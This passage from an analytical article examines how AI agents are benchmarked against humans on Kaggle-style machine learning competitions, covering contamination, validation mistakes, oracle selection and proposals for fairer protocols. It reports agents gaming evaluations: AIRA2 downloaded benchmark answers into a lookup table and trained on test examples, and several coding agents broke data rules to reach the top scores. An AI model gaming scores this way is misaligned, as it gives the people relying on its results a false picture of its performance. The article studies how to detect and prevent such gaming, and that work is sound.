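Tan and colleagues also checked whether improvements during the search carried over to Kaggle. They submitted all the earlier solutions that led to the final one in each of the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked runs. In one of the two best runs, the rank rose from 557th to 18th over 17 generations. In one of the two worst, the validation score improved by 10% while the share of teams beaten fell from 31.5% to 26.0%.

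The test data in that competition came from a later period than the training data, but AgentGA had validated on randomly chosen training rows. In the other poor run, 51% of the rows in a random validation set had an exact duplicate in the training data, so a model could do well on those rows by memorizing them. Tan and colleagues caution that they have not shown that these validation problems caused the poor results, but either could mislead an agent without any adaptive overfitting.

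Jin and colleagues give an even clearer example from a contest on forecasting how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels would produce and use. One agent's solution had an average error of 29 on validation data and 234 on the private test. It relied on measurements from two hours before each forecast, but in the real task measurements arrived two days late, so the missing values became zeros at prediction time. Validating on a fresh sample of the training data would also have given a misleadingly low error, because the mistake was in how the agent had set up validation.

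### Entering competitions before they end

Entering an agent in a competition that is still running avoids two problems, because the agent is scored on the same rows as everyone else and nobody has yet published the winning solution. *CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent entered in eight such competitions beat 92.6% of human competitors on average. The last column below shows which medals the reported ranks would earn under MLE-bench's rules if those ranks were final.

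| Competition | Rank when reported | Teams | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Gold |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Bronze |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | Silver |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Silver |

Li and colleagues describe these ranks as live positions in ongoing competitions, so they were public ranks. Other teams could still join or overtake CoMind, and third place among 51 teams means little if hundreds more enter later. Li and colleagues report no final private ranks in their main text.

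CoMind's ranks in all eight live competitions would have earned medals, but its medal rate on MLE-bench was 36%. Incomplete fields in the live competitions probably explain some of the difference, and the choice of competitions could too. Access to other people's published code doesn't explain it, because CoMind had that access in both settings. That access does affect how to interpret the live ranks, since CoMind failed to improve on the best public notebook in three of the eight competitions.

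One of those three was Impostor Hunt, where competitors had to tell which of two texts was fake. CoMind had only ten validation examples and reached 100% accuracy on them within seven hours, after which it had no way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. It still ranked in the top 3%, probably helped by what other competitors had shared.

For an October 2025 competition, Luo, Du and colleagues (*AgentDS Technical Report*, 2026) generated completely new synthetic datasets for 17 business problems, such as predicting loan defaults and the shelf life of food. They designed the problems so that standard methods would do poorly without some knowledge of the industry. Twenty-nine teams competed for ten days and could use any AI tools. After the competition, Luo and colleagues ran several AI systems without human help and worked out where they would have ranked. Three coding agents would have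 come 9th, 10th and 11th. Models that wrote one program without seeing any results would have come between 11th and 14th.

Those ranks are hard to interpret. The coding agents had only ten minutes per problem, compared with the teams' ten days. But Luo and colleagues counted each agent's best submission, which is a form of oracle selection. Teams also scored zero on any problem they skipped, and the median team's overall score was only 0.156 out of 1, so an agent could pass many teams just by attempting every problem.

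DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* ranks agents separately by the submission they chose and by their best one. An agent's result can differ considerably between the two, because agents often chose a model that did very well on the training data but worse on the leaderboard than one of their earlier versions. Only the ranking by chosen submission is comparable with that of a person who must also choose before seeing the result.

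Some of the strongest Kaggle results of 2026 came from people directing agents. The winner of the March Playground competition, on predicting which telephone customers would leave, explained on an NVIDIA blog that the winning entry combined 150 models selected from 850. A person guided the agents that helped build them. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes a three-month geology competition in which his team finished 93rd out of more than 6,000. Agents wrote essentially all of his code, but he decided what to try next. These results show that agents can do most of the programming in a medal-winning entry, but not that they could have won the medals without human direction.

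Agents working more independently have done well in other kinds of contest. According to PulseAugur's *AI agent tops OpenAI hiring competition with autonomous research*, Weco's agent Aiden ran for 22 days in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest and set seven of its 47 official records, more than any human participant. Aiden and people also built on some of each other's work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. This is strong evidence that the system can solve new problems, but a programming contest doesn't require competitors to judge whether a model will work on unseen data.

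### Contamination

Ranking an agent on an old competition's original test rows does not rule out contamination, which is a model's prior exposure to the data or solutions. Adaptive overfitting shows up on new rows from the same competition, because a script chosen for its luck with particular rows will do worse on others. But a remembered winning solution will do well on the new rows too, because it is a good solution. The agent's score is then accurate for that competition but a poor guide to its performance on the next one.

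Re-cut test sets add a further risk because their labels come from Kaggle's public training data, which has been online for years. Someone may have used those labels to train a model that an agent can download. For this reason, Li and colleagues did not let CoMind use public datasets on MLE-bench. It could read only other competitors' code and discussions.

Chan and colleagues tested for contamination in two ways. First, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition by averaging the probabilities it gave to each word or word fragment in the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. If GPT-4o had been relying on remembered solutions, it should have done better in the more familiar competitions, but they found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

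They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove Kaggle's name and other clues. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Given the standard errors, the true drop could still be about two points, or roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The model could also have recognized a competition from its data. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model had completed several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset after seeing the first few.

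These results are reassuring about GPT-4o, which rarely won medals, but Chan and colleagues do not guarantee that they will hold for later models. A stronger model may have memorized more and be better at turning a partly remembered idea into working code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that a longer search gives a model more chances to recall a known solution, so some of the benefit of extra computing time could come from memory.

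Agents could also find the winners' own explanation of how they won a competition. Jin and colleagues point out that some agents search the web while working on a competition, with no reported restriction to material about other competitions. Other agents use libraries of Kaggle advice, which carry the same risk.

Excluding a competition by name isn't enough to hide its solutions from an agent, because later competitions may build on it. For example, Kaggle's second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest builds on the first, according to its description, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winner. An agent tested on the first contest could therefore learn the winning method from the second.

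In October 2026, Jin and colleagues introduced MLE-InsightBench to deal with this problem. They grouped 160 Kaggle competitions into 12 subject areas and chose one from each as a target. An agent may use lessons from the other 148, none of which could have been influenced by a target, either as a later edition of it or by reusing its solutions. Jin and colleagues used a list of 1,985 web address patterns to stop the program that compiled the lessons from opening links to the targets' solutions. The agent that attempted the targets had no web search.

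With the permitted lessons, the agent's average private score rose from 0.30 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is the worst run on a task and 1 is the best. It improved on all 12 targets, 11 of them by a statistically significant amount. An agent that gets better after reading about Kaggle competitions may therefore be learning methods that carry over to new problems, as people do, rather than copying the answer.

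MLE-InsightBench controls what an agent reads during the test but not what its language model saw in training, which could have included the targets' winning solutions. That exposure could have raised the agent's scores both with and without the lessons, but it would not by itself explain the improvement, because the agent used the same model in both cases.

### From medals to research

A Kaggle medal is evidence that an agent has several skills AI research requires, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and working out why a model performs badly. But Kaggle's organisers have already done some of the hardest research work. Chan and colleagues selected competitions with clear questions, clean data and a fixed metric, and they acknowledge that real research often starts with none of these.

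AIRS-Bench is closer to research, with 20 tasks taken from recent machine learning papers, including predicting molecular properties, forecasting, and answering questions about text. An agent has to beat the best published result instead of a field of competitors. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2, the agent they had tested on MLE-bench, for about 72 hours per task, and it beat the best published result on 11 of the 20.

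They then read all of its code and found problems in five of the 11:

- On a set of questions about company finances, AIRA2 downloaded the original answers and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78.
- On a test of what pronouns refer to, it trained on examples from the benchmark's own test set.
- On a programming task, it used a model that had probably seen the benchmark during training.
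- On two tasks about comparing sentences, it used models that other people had already trained for almost the same purpose. This involved no leaked answers, but most of the success came from the models it had downloaded.

AIRA2 had six clean results out of 20, a success rate of 30%. Including the five that were not clean would have raised the rate to 55%. A better way of choosing among AIRA2's solutions would not have caught the problem, because the lookup table would have scored perfectly on any validation set whose answers were also in the downloaded files.

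Four of the six clean results were predictions of molecular properties, with errors 8% to 29% lower than the published best. The other two were on another pronoun task and on forecasting demand for shared rides. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the techniques, such as combining several models and averaging their parameters during training, as typical of Kaggle rather than fundamental advances. Beating a published result this way is useful, but a research lab also needs people or agents who can decide which results are worth trying to beat.

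AIRS-Bench also still gives the agent a score to improve. Most of the difficulty in Kaggle is raising a score, which an agent can do by trying hundreds of scripts. This doesn't help when there is no score, and laboratory work may depend instead on working with undocumented code or knowing what a colleague meant by a request.

### Why research has no private leaderboard

A private leaderboard can expose overfitting because the organizers fixed the question and the metric in advance and kept some of the answers secret. Open-ended research rarely allows this, because choosing the question and the metric is part of the work, and researchers often change both after seeing early results. Suppose an agent measures a new method in ten ways and reports only the result that looks best. Fresh data would show whether the gain on that measure was real, but not that the method had failed on the other nine.

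Research findings are also meant to apply more widely than a Kaggle entry. Kaggle can score a competitor's model or predictions in minutes. A researcher might conclude that a change to the training procedure improves language models, and testing that properly means trying the change with other data and at other model sizes. The most important test may be a training run too expensive to repeat, and by the time anyone does that run, the change will probably have been combined with several others.

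Public benchmarks only partly fill the gap. Researchers have already used the benchmarks' test sets many times, and agents can often download the answers, as AIRA2 did. It is possible to build a new test set, but Recht and colleagues' work on ImageNet shows how hard it is to match the original closely enough to tell overfitting from a change in the data.

Without such a final check, even an honest agent can mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose it tries 20 changes to a training procedure and none makes any difference. The best-scoring one will probably still look like an improvement by chance. Kaggle's private leaderboard would show no gain, but a laboratory may add the change to its standard procedure and build later experiments on it.

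## What would a fairer comparison of agents and humans look like?

In a fair comparison, agents and people would work on the same new problem, see the same kind of scores and be graded on the same test rows. MLE-bench mostly can't offer this, because it uses old competitions and Kaggle rarely released their test labels. A fairer protocol would take six steps. Researchers have tried most of them, but usually one or two at a time.

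### Choose competitions the model can't have seen

The experimenter would start with competitions that opened after the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text it learned from, so that the model can't have memorised the winning solutions.

Old competitions are becoming less suitable for a fair comparison. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. Developers also turn past competitions into practice tasks for agents. *MLExpert* (2026) describes 154 such tasks, and *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a similar pool.

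A recent opening date doesn't guarantee that the answers are new, so Sculley and colleagues recommend contests whose answers don't exist yet. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on software bugs and requests that people posted in the meantime.

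The main drawback is the time required. A three-month contest followed by a three-month freeze takes half a year, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. New competitions can also have leaks. In the SETI contest, the organisers processed the files in order of their labels, so competitors could predict the labels from the file timestamps. In a live contest, at least, everyone can exploit such a leak at the same time.

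### Give everyone the same scores and the same number of entries

An agent in a live competition would get public leaderboard scores under the same daily limit as a human team and select two final entries. This removes both the disadvantage of working without public scores and any advantage from extra ones. The limit has to apply to the developer rather than to each copy of the agent, because otherwise a developer could enter 50 copies and collect 50 times as many scores.

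For an old competition, the experimenter could imitate a public leaderboard by returning scores on part of the withheld test set. This leaves fewer rows for the final grade, which makes it noisier. At 90% accuracy, a score on 1,000 rows has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. If 300 of those rows become public, the standard deviation for a score on the remaining 700 is 1.13 points.

Agents and humans could both still overfit the public scores, which is fair because both have the same incentive to do so. They would remain unequal in time, hardware and teamwork. An agent that can write 500 scripts a day but submit only five would still depend mostly on its own validation data.

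### Grade outside the agent's reach

The agent should submit its code, and a separate program should run that code and score it on labels the agent can't read. Kaggle already does this in code competitions, where the submitted code has no network access. AIRA2's hidden data splits serve the same purpose during an agent's search. Scoring this way prevents false scores and direct copying of the answers, but it doesn't stop an agent from breaking other rules.

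A good example is *Identical Runs, Different Results*, in which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agents had 100,000 labelled flights for training and another 100,000 for checking their work. The final score was the chance that a model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a hidden set of one million flights.

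In the main experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Some trained on the labelled flights meant only for checking. Others computed features from the whole batch of flights they were predicting. Excluding these ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

Scores on the hidden set could not expose the cheating, because the flights meant for checking the model came from the same year as the hidden ones. Training on them gave the model relevant extra data and probably improved its predictions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how every delivered program used labels and statistics, then reading each suspicious case. This takes work and requires developers to hand over their code.

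### Rerun human solutions on the agent's test rows

When an old competition's test set has been re-cut, the human scores come from different rows than the agent's. An experimenter who has to use such a competition can fix this by retraining published human solutions on the agent's training data and scoring them on the agent's test rows.

The experimenter would need human solutions from near each medal cut-off, not just the winner's. Suppose ten solutions originally scored around the bronze cut-off of 90.4%, and they average half a point more on the new rows. The new rows are then easier, so the cut-off should rise to about 90.9%. Training these solutions on the same reduced data as the agent also removes the agent's disadvantage of having fewer examples.

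Popular competitions offer plenty of solutions to choose from, as the notebook counts from Bhushan and colleagues show. But published notebooks aren't a random sample of entries, old code often needs old software, and a winning solution may combine dozens of models.

The method can also favour the humans. A re-cut test set usually comes from Kaggle's public training data, which the original teams used to tune their solutions. Retraining on fewer rows doesn't undo that tuning, so the human scores may be slightly too high. A rerun also doesn't correct for contamination or the agent's newer tools.

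### Fix the final choice before anyone sees a test score

The developer would state in advance which competitions the agent would attempt and how many runs it would make. After the runs, the agent would name its final entries, and the organiser would record a digital fingerprint of each file before grading it. These steps would rule out oracle selection, stopping at the first medal and replacing a competition that went badly.

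The cost is a lower headline figure, but one closer to what a user without the test labels would get.

The agent can still benefit from several attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took three runs at a time, rejected any that broke the rules and chose the one that scored best on the 100,000 flights used for checking. The median score on the hidden flights was 0.0081 higher than with one attempt. For comparison, the starting program scored 0.7148 and the agents' results were around 0.74.

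### Limit what developers learn between versions

The first five steps protect a single test, but developers will then change the agent and want to test it again. Under a Ladder-style rule, they would get feedback only when a new version clearly beats their previous best, or just one bit per version, as Bertran and colleagues did within a single agent's search. The rule should apply to the overall result, because separate results for every competition reveal much more.

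The organiser would have to keep the labels on its own server, and developers would lose the detailed results that help them find bugs. They could debug on old competitions instead.

Even then, the guarantee for new competitions would be weak. Suppose the 75 competitions in MLE-bench were a random sample of all Kaggle competitions, and a developer could test 50 versions with at most seven improvements. With competitions in place of validation rows, Bertran and colleagues' basic formula gives a margin of 19 percentage points for the first version and 32 for the fourth improvement. The Ladder can slow overfitting to a fixed set of competitions, but developers still need new ones to test whether an improvement carries over.

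The table lists the closest attempt at each step.

| Step | Closest attempt | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| New competitions | Li and colleagues entered CoMind in eight live contests | Final private ranks |
| Equal scores and entries | Luo and colleagues graded agents and teams with the same system | Agents had ten minutes per problem and counted their best submission |
| Outside grading | Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reran and audited every delivered program in their main experiment | Human competitors |
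| Human solutions on the agent's rows | Chan and colleagues checked some "gold" submissions | Solutions from near every cut-off |
| Choice fixed in advance | Tan and colleagues submitted to Kaggle only after all their runs had finished | Recent competitions, which they themselves call for |
| Ladder-style feedback | Bertran and colleagues used it within a search on eight tasks | Use across versions of an agent |

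The fourth and sixth steps are still essentially proposals for agent leaderboards.

### Which numbers to report

Reporting three scores for each competition would show where an agent went wrong: the validation score of its chosen model, that model's test score, and the best test score among all its candidates. Suppose these are 84%, 80% and 80.5%. The validation score was four points too high, but choosing a different candidate could have raised the test score by at most half a point. If the best test score were 83% instead, selection might be a serious problem, although some of the three-point gap would be due to chance, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated.

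A medal rate needs a percentile rank beside it, because small changes near a cut-off affect it so much. Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculate the percentile rank as

*P* = 100 × (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of entries and *R* is the agent's place. The original score should appear as well, because both figures can jump on crowded leaderboards.

Each figure also needs a confidence interval. OpenAI asks developers to run MLE-bench at least three times and report the average with its standard error, which reflects only the variation between runs. MLEvolve, for example, scored 61.3% with a standard error of 1.3 points. That error is a reasonable guide to how much its average would vary if it attempted the same 75 competitions again. If the score is used to estimate performance on other competitions of the same kind, the standard error could be as high as 5.6 points, giving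 a 95% interval of about 50% to 72%.

Resampling, also known as the bootstrap, can include every source of luck:

1. Draw 75 competitions at random from the original 75, allowing repeats.
2. For each one drawn, draw the agent's runs at random in the same way.
3. For each run, draw the test rows at random and recalculate the agent's score. If human predictions are available, score them on the same rows.
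4. Recalculate the medal rate and percentile rank.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

Pooling all the attempts would make the interval too narrow, because it would count three runs on one competition as three separate competitions. *FAER* (2026), a study of training methods for maths problems, tested three trained models on 256 problems. It averaged the three results for each problem and resampled the problems, instead of treating all 768 results as independent.

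Resampling can't make up for having very few runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses five random seeds per method and notes that even five give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between seeds. On one of its two benchmarks, changing the seed moved accuracy at least 1.6 times as much as changing the sample of questions.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how many runs it can take to rank agents on a single task. They ran six pairings of an agent and a language model 52 times each. The typical spread between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs ranked the weaker pairing higher 28% to 44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Running all of MLE-bench 39 times, at 24 hours per competition, would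 take 70,200 hours on a graphics processor, but an average over its 75 competitions needs fewer repeats because some of the luck cancels out.

Intervals can also show which parts of a ranking are more reliable. *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (2026), about a contest in simulated astronomical surveys, gives 90% intervals for the ranks of 102 teams. The intervals for the top ten teams covered at most two places, while the typical interval for teams ranked 31st to 60th covered 20.

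*EurekAgent* (2026) shows why results on a small benchmark need a confidence interval. It reports a medal rate of 85.71%, which is six medals in seven competitions with one run each. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 42% to almost 100%. The next-best agent won five medals. *EurekAgent* also used earlier agents' results to choose a mix of easy and hard competitions, so the seven were not a random sample.

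The most precise comparison with a human solution uses both sets of predictions on the same rows. Suppose that out of 10,000 rows, only the agent is right on 260 and only the human solution is right on 200. The agent's lead is 60 rows, or 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about

√(260 + 200) / 10,000 = 0.21 points.

That's good evidence of a real difference. If the two had scored these same accuracies, around 90%, on separate sets of 10,000 rows, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.42 points, and the lead could easily be luck. MLE-bench saves the human scores but not the human predictions, so comparing predictions on the same rows usually requires rerunning the human solutions.

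### A worked correction

In an illustrative example, a developer reports that its agent won medals in 62 of 100 competitions. According to the logs, in 20 of the 100 competitions the developer ran the agent several times and reported the run with the best test score. The agent won 16 of its 62 medals in those 20 competitions.

Dropping those 20 competitions leaves 46 medals in the other 80, or 57.5%. But the 20 might have been unusually easy or hard, so it's better to keep them and use the run with the best validation score in each. If that gives ten medals instead of 16, the medal rate is 56%.

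The next correction is for luck at the cut-off. Let *s* be the chance that an entry good enough for a medal receives one, and *f* the chance that an entry not good enough receives one anyway. If the agent deserves medals in a share *t* of competitions, its expected medal rate is

*m* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*), which gives *t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The agent deserved medals in about 61% of competitions if *s* = 85% and *f* = 10%, but in only 51% if *s* = 90% and *f* = 20%.

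| Calculation (illustrative) | Medal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 62% | 52% to 72% |
| Test-selected runs dropped | 57.5% | 47% to 68% |
| Test-selected runs replaced | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| Replaced, then corrected with *s* = 85%, *f* = 10% | 61% | 48% to 74% |
| Replaced, then corrected with *s* = 90%, *f* = 20% | 51% | 37% to 65% |

The intervals allow for the choice of competitions but treat *s* and *f* as known. In practice, the experimenter would have to estimate both by simulating the noise in each competition, and the result would depend heavily on how many of the agent's entries were near a cut-off. The six-point correction for test selection is much more certain, because it comes directly from the logs.

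### Are live competitions the best standard?

Sculley and colleagues think AI researchers should rely much less on fixed benchmarks. They argue that a language model's performance matters most on problems unlike anything it has seen, and that test data stops being new once someone publishes it or sends it to a model over the internet. A benchmark that is public so that others can repeat the test therefore can't stay free of leaks. They would give up exact repeatability to avoid leaks. In a competition, thousands of teams can try a problem at once while it is still new to all of them.

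The argument about leaks is strong, though all but one of the people who wrote the paper worked at Kaggle, and the other had done the work there. Competitions also have practical drawbacks. An agent may have to run for months, and there are few competitions to enter. Yao counted 27 medal-eligible Kaggle competitions in 2024. If an agent entered each of them once and won medals in about half, its medal rate would have a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points. Research competitions are scarcer still. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from machine learning research competitions and was intended to grow, but Jin and colleagues noted in October 2026 that it had only seven.

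The human competitors also change from one contest to the next. An agent that beats 80% of teams this year and 70% next year may not have got worse. Organisers could enter the same reference programs, such as AutoGluon, in every contest to help determine whether the field got stronger or the agent got weaker.

A harder problem is that human competitors now use AI themselves. In Luo and colleagues' competition, for example, agents were ranked against people who had AI help available. That may be the more useful comparison for an employer, but it can't show how an agent compares with people working alone. A separate contest that banned human competitors from using AI could show this, if the organisers could enforce the ban.

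Sculley and colleagues also consider the objection that a deadline shuts out good ideas that arrive later. They reply that combining the submissions to a Kaggle contest hardly ever improves on the best ones, so the competitors must have extracted nearly everything they could from the data. This shows that the other submissions contained little that the best ones lacked, but it doesn't rule out a better method appearing the following year.

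Live competitions are better for comparing agents with humans, but a fixed benchmark is more practical for comparing two versions of an agent, because both can attempt the same tasks on the same hardware.

### Separate tables or disclosure columns?

Among the users who argued over hundredwz's submission and other MLE-bench entries, some wanted a separate table for agents with test-set feedback, and others wanted a single table with disclosure columns.

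There is a good case for adding columns for running time and hardware. According to the user who reviewed the published code, entries ran for 12 to 36 hours, and one had up to seven times as much graphics-processor power as another. Readers can roughly allow for such differences, but they can't work out what an agent would have scored without test-set feedback. Entries that used this feedback belong in a separate table, and the extra columns are useful in both tables.

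Neither arrangement works if it depends on developers' statements. Readers can check warlockee's statement that Orze received no test-set signals by inspecting the agent's code, but they can't do this for an agent whose code is private. OpenAI plans to mark which results come from the corrected second version of MLE-bench. If OpenAI also kept the test labels on its own server and graded only final entries, the maintainers would no longer have to rely on developers' statements about test-set feedback during a run.
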